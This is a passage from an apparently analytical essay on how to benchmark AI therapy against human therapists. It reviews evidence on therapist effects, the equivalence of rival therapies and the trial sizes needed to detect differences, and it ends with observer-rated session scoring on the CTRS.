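A 1991 meta-analysis, also led by Crits-Christoph, found an average therapist effect of 8.6% across 27 treatment groups, with a range from 0 to nearly 50%. In 2013 Baldwin and Imel reviewed 46 studies and found an effect of about 3% in clinical trials and 7% in routine care. A smaller effect in trials makes sense because researchers select, train and supervise the therapists and give them a manual, which should make them more alike.

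Then Johns and colleagues reviewed the next five years of research and found the reverse, 8.2% in trials and 5% in routine care. They had only three trials, with estimates from 1% to 29%, so the reversal may be due to chance. But trials might also produce higher figures because, as Wampold and Brown point out, they recruit similar patients, which reduces the patient variance in the ICC's denominator. If the therapist variance stays at 5 and the patient variance drops from 95 to 55, the ICC rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the therapists differ as much as before. So an ICC from one group of patients can't be applied to another without checking how varied each group is.

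Most of these studies were also small. According to Johns and colleagues, the median study in Baldwin and Imel's review had nine therapists. *Patterns of therapist variability* (Saxon and Barkham, 2012), one of the largest single studies, covers 119 therapists and 10,786 patients in counselling and psychological therapy services in Britain's National Health Service. Most patients had about six sessions and went to the next available therapist. The therapist effect was 6.6%. The share of patients who reliably recovered on the CORE-OM ranged from 23.5% to 95.6% across therapists.

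That range could partly reflect luck and differences in how difficult caseloads are, so it doesn't prove that some therapists are four times as good as others. A therapist with 30 patients and a true recovery rate of 60% would often score anywhere between 42% and 78% by luck. Saxon and Barkham therefore estimated how far each therapist was from average after adjusting for how ill the patients were and how many were at risk of harming themselves or others. The 95% confidence interval included the average for 79 of the 119 therapists. Another 21 were reliably better than average and 19 reliably worse. If all 119 had been equally good, about six would have fallen outside by chance, so the 40 who did are strong evidence of real differences. But two thirds of the therapists couldn't be told apart from average, with about 90 patients each.

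After the adjustment, eight of the 19 therapists in the below-average group were not among the 19 with the lowest raw recovery rates. A ranking by raw recovery rate, which a health service or an AI company would find easiest to compile, would have put eight other therapists in their place.

Saxon and Barkham's figures also have two weaknesses that could affect a benchmark for AI. The figures cover only patients whose treatment had a planned ending, so therapists whose unhappy patients dropped out could look better than they were. Saxon and Barkham also couldn't separate the effects of therapists from those of clinics, because many clinics had only one or two therapists in the data. If one clinic had shorter waiting lists or a richer neighbourhood, any benefit to patients would count as an effect of its therapists.

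Some more recent estimates are lower. Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, analysed a German trial of two therapies for chronic depression and found a therapist effect of 1.1%. But the 79 therapists treated only 255 patients, about three each, so the interval is wide, from 0 to 8.1%. That range is compatible with no difference between therapists and with nearly all of the averages above.

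*Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports that therapists accounted for 1.5% of the variance in how clients' anxiety changed and 1.4% for depression. These low estimates are harder to attribute to a small sample, because they come from 44 therapists and 8,145 clients in routine care. In this kind of treatment, clients work through standard online lessons with some support from a therapist, which probably leaves the therapist less room to help or do harm.

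*Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern within one Dutch trial. Therapists accounted for 2–6% of the variance in a tightly scripted form of CBT and 10–16% in a more flexible psychodynamic therapy, depending on the measure. The trial had 59 therapists, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three measures, the clinician's rating of depression. The two groups of therapists also differed in profession, since all the psychiatrists were in the psychodynamic group.

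Therapists also differ more in their results with more severely distressed patients. In Saxon and Barkham's data, the therapist effect was between 1% and 3% for people who scored like the general population at the start, and rose to 10% for the most distressed. The estimate for the least distressed rests on few patients, but Wampold and Brown found the same pattern, and it fits what Ricks saw in 1974. With mildly distressed users, the best therapists get only slightly better results than average ones, so beating the best is hardly more difficult than beating the average. A company could therefore truthfully claim superhuman performance with these users, even though the claim would mean less for them than for more distressed users.

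### One depression trial, two conclusions

In 2006 two teams published opposite findings, in the same journal issue and from the same data, on whether therapists differ in their patients' outcomes. Both used a large trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health, in which 17 therapists gave either CBT or interpersonal therapy, which works on a patient's relationships. Kim, Wampold and Bolt (2006) concluded in *Therapist effects in psychotherapy* that therapists accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. Irene Elkin, who had coordinated the trial, and three colleagues found no significant therapist effects.

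Part of the disagreement came from the statistical models. Kim and colleagues compared scores before and after treatment. Lutz and colleagues explain that Elkin's team modelled each patient's repeated assessments during treatment as a third level, below patients and therapists, and suggested that earlier studies had found effects because they left this level out. Elkin's team also worried about outliers. In a large trial of treatments for alcohol problems, one of the 54 therapists had produced most of the apparent effect.

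But the two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of Kim and colleagues' estimates weren't statistically significant either. Their 8% is an average of estimates ranging from 1% to 12% across several questionnaires, samples and models. For the same therapists on the Hamilton scale, their simpler model gave 6.9% when it included only patients who completed treatment and 0.8% when it also included those who dropped out.

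The trial was too small to settle how much therapists differ. Each therapist had between 4 and 11 patients. For 17 therapists with seven patients each and a true ICC of 8%, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points. Kim and colleagues reported the best estimate, and Elkin's team reported that the data couldn't rule out zero. Both were right, but either paper alone would mislead a reader about how much was known. Lutz and colleagues responded by using more data, from 60 therapists and 1,198 patients, and found that therapists explained 8% of the total variance in scores, or 17% of the variance in how fast patients improved. The second figure is higher because its denominator leaves out session-to-session fluctuations.

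### How much better the best are

A therapist effect of 5% is a reasonable round figure for routine care. It sounds negligible, but variance is in squared units. If we set the SD of patients' outcomes to 1, after adjusting for their starting scores, the variance between therapists is 0.05 and the SD between therapists is

$$\sigma_T = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$$

If therapists' abilities follow a bell curve, the top tenth are on average 1.755 SDs above the mean, so their patients do better than the average therapist's by

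$$1.755 \times 0.22 \approx 0.39$$

If adjusted PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5, patients of a typical top-tenth therapist would score about 2 points better than equally ill patients of an average one. A patient of the top-tenth therapist would do better about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The top 1% of therapists would be 0.60 SD above the mean if the bell curve holds that far out, but a few hundred therapists are too few to check that.

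So far this describes the therapists who really are the best. Researchers can only see who *looks* best, and for that they have to rely on a limited number of patients. Like a questionnaire score, a therapist's average has a reliability, which depends on the number of patients, *n*:

$$R = \frac{n \times ICC}{1 + (n-1) \times ICC}$$

With 30 patients and an ICC of 0.05, this is 1.5 / 2.45, or 0.61. The therapists in the top tenth will appear about 0.50 above average. Some of them rank that high because they happened to get patients who did well, so the best estimate of their true advantage is 0.61 × 0.50, or about 0.31. This correction, called shrinkage, accounts for regression to the mean.

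The correction is an average for the group, and estimates for individual therapists are much less certain. If a therapist's 30 patients did 0.50 better than expected, our best guess at the therapist's true effect is 0.31, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.58. This therapist could be anywhere from roughly the 56th percentile of the profession to above the 99th. Only a little over half of the therapists who appear to be in the top tenth based on 30 patients really belong there.

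The next table shows how the numbers depend on the therapist effect and caseload. All advantages are relative to the average therapist, in SDs of adjusted outcomes.

| Therapist effect | True top tenth | Looks like top tenth on 10 patients | On 30 patients | On 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

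An AI that beats the average therapist by 0.25 is therefore better than the top tenth if the true therapist effect is 1%, and clearly worse if it is 5%. Even at 5%, it would beat therapists selected as the best on the basis of 10 patients each, because selection from so few patients is inaccurate, but the real top tenth would still be well ahead of it.

A trial's *d* can be compared with a benchmark from a therapist study only if both use the same denominator. Trials usually divide by the SD of raw scores, which is larger than the SD after adjustment for starting scores. In Wampold and Brown's data, the true top tenth of therapists would be about 5 points better than average, which is 0.41 adjusted SDs but only 0.29 raw SDs.

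### Do the best therapists stay the best?

Therapists' past results help predict their future ones, which suggests that rankings reflect more than luck. Wampold and Brown split each therapist's caseload in two by date, ranked therapists on their earlier patients, and then looked at how the later patients did. Among the 73 therapists with at least nine patients in each half, 35% of the later patients of therapists who had ranked in the top quarter reliably improved, compared with 22% for the bottom quarter. When the minimum was three patients in each half, the gap was smaller, at 32% against 25%.

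These results are close to what shrinkage predicts. With an ICC of 0.052 and nine earlier patients per therapist, the top quarter's later patients should finish about 2.1 points better than expected and the bottom quarter's 2.1 points worse. They actually finished 1.8 points better and 2.3 points worse. Past results therefore help predict how a therapist's later patients will do, but much less than the original ranking seems to suggest. Even among the therapists with the best earlier results, nearly two thirds of later patients didn't reliably improve.

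A therapist's ranking on one outcome is also a weak predictor of their ranking on another. Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, studied 68 therapists and 5,582 clients at a Dutch mental health organisation that gave everyone the same kind of brief therapy. Therapists accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the change in clients' OQ-45 scores, 3.8% in satisfaction, 4.7% in whether clients dropped out and 7.2% in the number of sessions. Therapists' standings on the different outcomes correlated only weakly, at 0.32 at most, which is evidence against the idea that some therapists are excellent all round.

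Low reliability would weaken these correlations even if the true ones were high, so they don't prove that the skills are unrelated. On average, 38% of a therapist's clients had no change score, which adds to the uncertainty. Still, there is no good evidence for a single ranking of therapists that an AI could top.

How a therapist ranks against others may depend on which therapy they give. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) combined five depression trials in which the same 30 therapists had treated patients with both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. On average, the two therapies did equally well, but 14 of the therapists (47%) did better with one of them by at least 0.2 SD, and the largest difference was 0.65 SD. The estimates for individual therapists are rough because there were so few therapists, but the overall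 variation was statistically significant. A therapist who usually works psychodynamically might be outstanding in her own practice but mediocre in a trial that requires her to follow a CBT manual. An AI that outperformed her in that trial might not outperform her at psychodynamic therapy.

### Experience and self-assessment

A therapist's years of experience are a very weak predictor of their results. Because outcome data are scarce, an AI company could select therapists by seniority instead, for example by recruiting clinicians with 20 years in practice, but these may not be the best therapists.

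Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists who treated 6,591 patients at a US university counselling centre. They followed the therapists for 4.7 years on average, and some for nearly 18. Earlier studies mostly compared junior with senior therapists at a single point in time, but this one could show whether the same therapists improved. On average they got slightly worse, with their patients' improvement shrinking by 0.012 SD a year, or about one fewer successful treatment per 148 patients. The decline remained when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, how long they stayed and how old the therapists were.

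The decline is too small to worry about. The lack of improvement matters more, because therapists at this centre had better conditions for improving than usual. Patients filled in the OQ-45 before every session, and therapists could see the scores. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that therapists also need to set specific goals, rehearse difficult conversations and analyse their mistakes, as musicians and surgeons do.

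The trend over time was upward for 39% of the therapists. If nobody had changed, about half of the trends would have been upward by chance, so the figure doesn't show that 39% had learned to do better. The centre's therapists were also very similar, with an ICC of about 1%. Experience did seem to slightly reduce the number of patients who quit after one or two sessions.

In Wampold and Brown's data, age, gender, type of degree and years of practice explained almost none of the differences between therapists. The therapists averaged 21 years of experience, so the study had few beginners and can't be used to judge how much the first years of training add. According to Jarrett, Okiishi's team also found no effect of therapists' training or theoretical orientation.

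Asking therapists how good they are doesn't work either. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Walfish and colleagues showing that therapists tend to overestimate their own effectiveness, and other work showing that they often fail to recognise when a patient is getting worse. In a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed professionally over their careers, which may be true in some sense, but the outcome data don't show it.

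Therapists can misjudge their own skill because they have no comparison group, and because disappointed patients often just stop coming, so the therapist never hears how they are. An experienced clinician's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a trial has found a therapist good enough to compare with an AI.

### Real differences, uncertain names

Researchers read this evidence in two ways, and the data support both. One reading is that it clearly matters which therapist a patient sees. In Saxon and Barkham's study, 77% of the above-average therapists' patients recovered, compared with 46% of the below-average therapists' patients. The study used these same outcomes to group the therapists, so luck inflates the gap a little. Wampold and Brown's comparison of later patients avoids that problem and still shows a meaningful gap. Saxon and Barkham calculate that about 265 more of the 1,704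 patients seen by the 19 least effective therapists would have recovered if therapists with average recovery rates had treated them. Across a whole health service, that would mean thousands more recoveries.

On a sceptical reading, this evidence does not identify the best therapists. Few therapists have results from 100 comparable patients, and even with that many, some would be ranked wrongly. A therapist's rank may also change with the outcome measure, the treatment and the kind of patient. The therapists who look exceptional in one clinic's records are a mixture of very good therapists and good ones who had easier patients.

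We can test AI against a group of very good therapists even though we can't say with confidence that any one of them is in the top tenth. Uncertainty about individuals largely cancels out when we average over several. If researchers pick ten therapists who rank in the top tenth based on 30 patients each, the model's estimate of the group's true advantage is about 0.31, give or take 0.09. That would be a usable standard, provided that the ICC is right, that clinics haven't given some therapists easier patients, and that the ten do as well in a trial as they did in their own practice. An AI that beat them would have outperformed a group of very good therapists, though their average would still be below that of the real top tenth.

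## Why rival therapies come out about equal

The therapists in such a trial would also have to practise a particular kind of therapy. When researchers compare established therapies with each other, patients usually do about equally well whichever one they get, even though the schools of therapy disagree about what causes distress and how to relieve it. Psychologists call this the equivalence finding, or the Dodo bird verdict, after the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares at the end of a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. If nearly all serious treatments work about equally well, an AI that matches human therapists may be no more remarkable than any other treatment.

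### From an assumption to 277 comparisons

The Dodo's verdict entered psychology as the motto of a short theoretical paper, Rosenzweig's *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (1936). Rosenzweig noted that practitioners of psychoanalysis, Christian Science and treatment by persuasion could all point to cures, although their theories contradicted each other, so a cure couldn't prove the theory behind it. He had no trials to go on and assumed for the sake of argument that all methods succeeded equally often. He called this assumption "not well-founded" because some treatments very likely suited some cases better than others.

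Lester Luborsky and two colleagues gave the motto as their conclusion in 1975, after reviewing about 40 controlled studies. They counted how often one therapy had significantly beaten another and found no significant difference in most comparisons. In *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, a doctoral thesis on the dispute, Sanders (2026) explains that such a count can't establish equality because small trials usually fail to find small differences. Most of their comparisons will be ties even if some therapies are better.

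In *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, Smith and Glass (1977) averaged effect sizes from 375 studies instead of counting how many each therapy won. On average, treated clients finished 0.68 standard deviations better off than untreated ones. Behavioural therapies, such as gradually exposing a relaxed patient to what they fear, averaged about 0.8, and the others about 0.6. But researchers testing behavioural therapies measured outcomes sooner after treatment and relied more on subjective measures. In the 50 or so studies that compared both kinds of therapy with the same untreated group, the gap shrank to 0.07 (standard error 0.06). The average client was 22 years old, so the result may not hold for older or more seriously ill patients.

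Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, used only direct comparisons, and only between treatments that were meant to work. This excluded the dummy therapies that researchers sometimes invent as a control. They collected 277 comparisons from six journals. Since it is arbitrary whether "therapy A minus therapy B" or the reverse should count as positive, they assigned the signs at random and looked at how widely the differences were spread. They squared each difference $d_i$, divided it by the variance $v_i$ that sampling error would produce, and added up the results:

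$$Q = \sum \frac{d_i^2}{v_i}$$

If all the therapies were equally good, *Q* would be about 276. It was 241, so the differences were no larger than chance would produce. They were not larger in newer trials or between therapies that experts rated as very different.

The absolute differences averaged a little under 0.2, which Wampold and colleagues treated as an upper limit. The true differences could be well below that limit, because their figures imply a typical error of about 0.27 in each comparison, and errors of that size would produce an average of about 0.2 even between identical therapies. But *Q* is not very sensitive to small differences. The test would have had only an even chance of detecting true differences with a standard deviation of 0.1, though it would almost certainly have detected them if the standard deviation were 0.2.

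Individual trials sometimes produce a clear winner. Wampold and colleagues describe one from 1991 in which 3% of couples had divorced four years after insight-oriented marital therapy, compared with 38% after behavioural marital therapy. Neil Jacobson, a leading developer of the behavioural treatment, objected that the insight-oriented manual had allowed therapists to use sensitive techniques that the behavioural manual didn't mention. Such an argument is hard to settle from one trial, because supporters of the losing treatment can nearly always find some way in which the comparison was unfair.

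### What the therapies may have in common

The best-known explanation for the similar results is that most therapies work largely through ingredients they share, called common factors. Rosenzweig proposed several. Patients express painful feelings, spend time with someone whose personality may itself do them good, and get a consistent account of their troubles. Rosenzweig thought the account's consistency mattered more than its truth, because a consistent account gave patients a framework for putting themselves back together. He also thought the parts of a personality depend on each other, so a therapist who changed one important part would affect the rest, and it might not matter much where treatment started.

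Later lists are similar. Grencavage (1990) describes a 1940 meeting where therapists from rival schools, including Rosenzweig and Carl Rogers, agreed that support, insight, behaviour change and a good relationship with the patient were important. Researchers now study that relationship as the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Many would add hope, which a patient may gain simply from starting a treatment that seems credible.

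The American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 2* recounts a small 1964 experiment on whether explanations have to be true. A therapist gave four patients in intensive therapy the same six all-purpose interpretations, about a month apart, such as that the patient seemed to go through life apologising. The patient's anxiety dropped in most of the 24 instances. Rosenzweig would have expected this result, but a study of four patients with no control group can't establish much, and interpretations that vague may well have been true of all four.

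The equivalence finding is consistent with the common-factors explanation but doesn't prove it. Ibuprofen and paracetamol relieve many headaches about equally well in different ways, and CBT and psychodynamic therapy might do the same for depression. Comparing two complete therapies can't distinguish between these possibilities. To show that common factors produce the benefit, researchers would have to change the alliance or the credibility of the explanation given to patients and see whether outcomes changed too.

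### The case that some therapies are better

Many researchers, especially those who work on CBT, have never accepted that rival therapies work about equally well. Two of them, Stanley Rachman and Terence Wilson, wrote in 1980 that if this were true, we would have to give the absurd advice that people should seek any form of therapy, whatever their problem. Their objection is strongest for conditions where one treatment has an obvious rationale, such as exposure for a fear of spiders. Smith and Glass themselves estimated that behavioural therapies would do better than psychodynamic therapy for simple phobias.

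*Is cognitive-behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?* (2010) is David Tolin's review of trials comparing the two. According to a summary by the Beck Institute, which trains CBT therapists, CBT did better than psychodynamic therapy both at the end of treatment and at follow-up, but no better than interpersonal or supportive therapy. The advantage appeared in patients with anxiety or depression. Britain's Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, which appraised the review independently, considered its conclusions tentative because it could not rule out bias. In 2014 David Marcus and colleagues repeated Wampold's analysis on newer trials, separating the symptoms each treatment targeted from other outcomes. They found a modest advantage for CBT on the targeted symptoms, which averaging all outcomes could have hidden.

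One reason for caution is allegiance, a researcher's belief in one of the treatments being compared. Smith and Glass suspected that researchers tended to test the therapy they liked best and to choose clients and measures that favored it. Researchers might also train its therapists better without meaning to. In *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, Luborsky found an average difference of 0.20 between active treatments across 17 meta-analyses, which tended to shrink after a correction for allegiance. Tolin asked the original investigators about their allegiance. The stronger their allegiance to CBT, the better CBT did, but it kept a significant advantage after he adjusted for this.

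That adjustment could remove too little if researchers report only part of their allegiance. It could also remove some of the real difference between treatments if some researchers favour a treatment because they have seen it work better.

Weak comparators cause a similar problem. Wampold and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which eight of the 13 treatments classed as dynamic or humanistic had no therapeutic elements and could be viewed as a "straw man". A therapy that beats such a treatment may not beat psychodynamic therapy as its practitioners deliver it. *How to prove that your therapy is effective* gives mock advice to inventors of new therapies who want a favourable result: believe in the treatment strongly, recruit few patients, use a waiting list as the control, and avoid comparisons with existing treatments.

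Publication bias then makes the winning therapies more visible. *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy* examined 212 comparisons from trials of treatments for depression. Given the size of the trials, about 49% of the comparisons should have been statistically significant, but 58% were. Allegiance, weak comparators and selective publication mostly create false differences. Small samples can do this too, but they more often hide real ones. So the critics are right that the literature is flawed, but not all of its flaws are reasons to think there is an undiscovered best therapy.

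### What the newest analyses add

Sanders combined direct comparisons between serious treatments for diagnosed disorders. CBT did better than other families of therapy by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Treatments within the same family, such as two versions of CBT, differed by 0.24, so a therapy's family seems to be a poor guide to its results, although the two figures aren't quite comparable. Two versions of CBT have no natural order, so the 0.24 presumably averages the size of the differences regardless of which version did better. Chance inflates that kind of average, as it did in Wampold's analysis. Sanders also rated the overall risk of bias in the trials as high.

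An advantage of 0.15 or 0.2 would be small for one patient but important for a health service. Sanders calculates that with a *d* of 0.2, about one in nine people given the better treatment would do better than they would have on the other. In a national programme, tens of thousands of people could benefit.

*Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of CBT, pooled 375 trials with 32,968 patients. All the trials compared CBT with inactive controls, such as waiting lists and usual care, so the study can't show whether CBT beats rival therapies. Effects ranged from 0.31 for bipolar disorder to 1.27 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Trials for trauma used waiting lists more often, and a waiting list makes any treatment look better, so the results don't establish that CBT suits trauma far better than depression.

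For depression, Cuijpers and other colleagues have also run a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. If therapies A and B have both been tested against C, researchers can estimate how A would do against B. *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*, a 2025 trial report, summarises the results. All the common therapies did better than usual care and waiting lists. But of the 331 trials, 211 examined CBT and only 21 examined psychodynamic therapy. Only a third of all the trials had a low risk of bias. Comparisons between the less-studied therapies are therefore based on few trials and require many assumptions.

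Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?*, published in September 2026, examines how much publication bias has distorted estimates of therapy's overall benefit. Earlier researchers estimated an average effect of 0.72 with the usual method and 0.18 with one that attributes the larger effects of small trials to publication bias. According to the reanalysis, small trials may also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as more intensive treatment. In a narrower set of Western trials, several statistical methods gave an average of about 0.5. Effects were 0.23 larger in trials that compared therapy with a waiting list than in those that compared it with usual care, while the type of therapy generally made only a modest difference.

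The agreement between methods is reassuring, but it is partly due to the choice of trials. The reanalysis left out studies with negative effects, which raised the average, and five with unusual characteristics and very large effects, which lowered it. It also describes the 0.5 as the benefit over usual care, although some of the trials compared therapy with a waiting list. Based on its own estimate of how much waiting-list comparisons add to the effect, the benefit over usual care alone should be somewhat lower. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* puts the effect at 0.3 to 0.4 after adjusting for publication bias and poor trial quality. These results give little reason to prefer one major therapy for depression to another. The reanalysis concludes that small trials were enough to show that therapy works, but that ranking therapies will take much larger ones.

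### How many patients it takes to find a difference

We can work out how much larger. Suppose a trial has *n* patients in each arm, and set the standard deviation of their scores to 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that size, bad luck would push the result below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of success, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

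$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving the difference between two therapies quadruples the number of patients a trial needs to detect it. For comparison, *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* (Braun, Gregor and Tran, 2013) covered 53 randomised trials that compared therapies for depression directly. They had 3,965 patients in total, or about 37 per arm if each trial had two arms.

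| True difference (*d*) | In PHQ-9 points, if the SD is 5 | Patients needed per arm | Chance of detecting it with 37 per arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 63 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 392 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,568 | 7% |

So a typical trial could detect the difference between therapy and a waiting list, but would usually miss a difference of 0.2 between two therapies. Pim Cuijpers did the same calculation and allowed for a fifth of patients dropping out, which raises the number of patients needed per arm from 392 to 491. According to the National Elf Service's *Psychotherapies for adult depression*, he pointed out that no trial of psychotherapy for depression was that large.

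Adjusting for patients' starting scores cuts the number of patients needed by a quarter, to 294 per arm, if scores before and after treatment correlate at 0.5. Differences between therapists increase the number again. Trials on this scale are still feasible. *Evaluating an e-mental health program ("deprexis") as adjunctive treatment tool in psychotherapy*, the plan for a German trial that added an online programme to ordinary therapy, set a target of 800 participants to detect a difference of 0.2.

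Small trials also make the winners look better than they are. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* reviewed trials that had reported large differences between therapies, averaging 1.1 standard deviations. The trials had about 22 patients per arm, and raters judged more than half to be of moderately poor quality or worse. With so few patients, a difference has to reach about 0.6 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant result will overstate it at least threefold.

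Pooling trials partly solves the problem. Braun and colleagues pooled 53 trials and found the therapies equally effective at the end of treatment, except that supportive therapy did somewhat worse on patients' own ratings and on clinically significant change. At follow-up there were no significant differences. But pooling can't remove bias from the original trials, and even among 53 trials, few compare any given pair of therapies.

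### Equal, too close to tell, or as good as therapy gets

A tie may mean that two treatments really are about equally good. Showing this requires a narrow range of plausible differences, not just a non-significant result. Smith and Glass's pooled gap of 0.07 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.19, which is good evidence that behavioural and other therapies were close on average in the studies they pooled.

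Even then, an average can hide differences between patients. Wampold and colleagues cite a 1994 study of depressed people caring for a relative. CBT worked better for long-term caregivers, and psychodynamic therapy worked better for those who had started more recently. If the study had reported only each therapy's average, the two might have looked equally effective.

A trial may also find no difference because it had too few patients. Suppose a trial of the usual size, with 37 patients per group, compares an AI with therapists and finds exactly the same average outcome. The 95% interval for the difference still runs from −0.46 to 0.46 standard deviations. Therapy's benefit over control conditions is only 0.3 to 0.4 in the bias-adjusted estimates, so the trial can't rule out that the AI is nearly useless.

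Two therapies could also tie because both have done all that any treatment can, even though many patients don't recover. According to the 2025 trial report on psychodynamic therapy and CBT, more than half of depressed patients don't respond to therapy, and about a third reach remission. Researchers usually count a patient as having responded if their symptom score falls by at least half, and as in remission if few symptoms remain.

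Results in routine care look similar. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016) analysed the records of 4,034 patients in an English city who had CBT or counselling for depression. Only 45.2% reliably recovered. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 17.2 to 10.4, still above the usual cut-off of 10 and far above the 3.3 typical of people without a depressive disorder. CBT patients improved by one point more than counselling patients, a *d* of 0.16. But patients were not randomly assigned, and those in CBT had two more sessions on average, so CBT itself may not have caused the difference. Final scores were high enough that the scale could have registered a much larger improvement from a better treatment.

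Response rates can't refute a subtler version of the ceiling argument. Perhaps no conversation could help the patients who don't respond, because their depression comes from chronic pain or a debt they can't pay. Rosenzweig had something like this in mind in a 1936 footnote, where he called it a "far more pressing problem" that in so many cases all methods fail equally.

Some evidence suggests that talking therapy hasn't reached its limit even with these patients. *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* pooled trials of patients for whom at least two earlier treatments, drugs or therapy, had failed. Therapy reduced their symptoms by 0.49 standard deviations more than the control conditions. Many of these patients may have tried only drugs before, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. In Saxon and colleagues' data, the eight therapists who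 did reliably better than average had an average recovery rate of about 64%, although luck inflates that figure a little.

A new treatment may also have beaten CBT. Metacognitive therapy aims to change how people respond to their thoughts, for instance by helping them stop brooding, without disputing the thoughts themselves. *Metacognitive therapy for depression* describes a 2020 trial with 174 patients in which 74% recovered with this therapy and 52% with CBT. The confidence interval for that 22-point gap is about 8 to 36 points. Adrian Wells, who developed metacognitive therapy, co-authored the paper, and an earlier trial with 48 patients had found no difference. An independent team should therefore repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result. If the result holds up, CBT had not reached the limit of how well therapy can work.

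### What a tie with therapists would say about AI

An AI that follows a recognised method, offers a credible explanation and gets patients to cooperate has much of what the common-factors account requires. If that account is right, we should expect the AI to do about as well as a therapist without any exceptional skill. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, though. Wampold and colleagues counted a treatment as bona fide only if a therapist with at least a master's degree formed a relationship with the patient, and they excluded tape-recorded instructions. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* notes that therapy for depression seems to work about equally well face to face, by telephone and over the internet. That is encouraging for software, but telephone therapy still involves a human therapist.

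A tie in a small trial is weak evidence. Suppose an AI and average therapists treat 37 patients each. By the sample-size formula, the trial will find no significant difference 95% of the time if the AI is exactly as good as the therapists, and 86% of the time if it is worse by 0.2 standard deviations. If the AI is better by 0.39, the estimated advantage of the true top tenth of therapists when the therapist effect is 5%, the trial will still find no significant difference 61% of the time. A tie is therefore only slight evidence that the AI is ordinary, and gives almost no reason to think it exceptional.

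In a trial with 392 patients per arm, an AI as good as the top tenth of therapists would almost always beat average therapists. A tie would then be strong evidence that the AI isn't that good. It would also be strong evidence that the AI is a useful treatment, provided the therapists' patients did better than they would have without therapy.

If AI were much better than therapists, a trial of moderate size could probably show it. Suppose 65% of patients recovered with AI, compared with 45% with therapists, which is about the rate in Saxon and colleagues' data. A fair trial with about 95 patients per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

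## Judging the session instead of the patient

Even a trial with 95 patients per arm takes months. Scoring the conversation is much quicker, since a clinician can read a transcript or watch a recording and judge the therapist's work the same afternoon. Training programmes use these scores to decide whether students are ready to practise. The strongest evidence so far that AI outperforms the best human therapists also consists of such scores.

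### What an observer scores

The standard scale for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which dates from 1980. An observer gives the therapist 0 to 6 points on each of 11 items, so the maximum is 66. The usual threshold for competence is 40.

In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed CBT practitioners scored the same conversations between an AI therapist and an AI patient. The last column shows how well the practitioners agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

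| Item | What the therapist should do | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda | Settle with the patient what to work on | 0.46 |
| Feedback | Check how the patient is taking the session | 0.66 |
| Understanding | Grasp what the patient says and implies | 0.44 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Be warm, genuine and professional | 0.37 |
| Collaboration | Work with the patient as a team | 0.57 |
| Pacing | Use the time well | 0.72 |
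| Guided discovery | Ask questions that let patients reach their own conclusions | 0.23 |
| Focus | Pick out the thoughts or behaviours that matter most | 0.41 |
| Strategy for change | Have a promising plan | 0.55 |
| CBT techniques | Apply the methods skilfully | 0.35 |
| Homework | Set and review tasks between sessions | 0.70 |

The practitioners agreed most on pacing and homework, which are fairly easy to see in a transcript. They agreed least on guided discovery, which is central to CBT. A therapist using guided discovery asks the man who eats lunch alone what he has actually seen his colleagues do, and lets him notice how weak his evidence is, rather than telling him that they probably like him. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a given exchange is closer to asking or telling.

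A total score can hide large gaps. Reaching 40 takes an average of 3.6 points per item, so a therapist who scores 4 on ten items and never mentions homework still passes.

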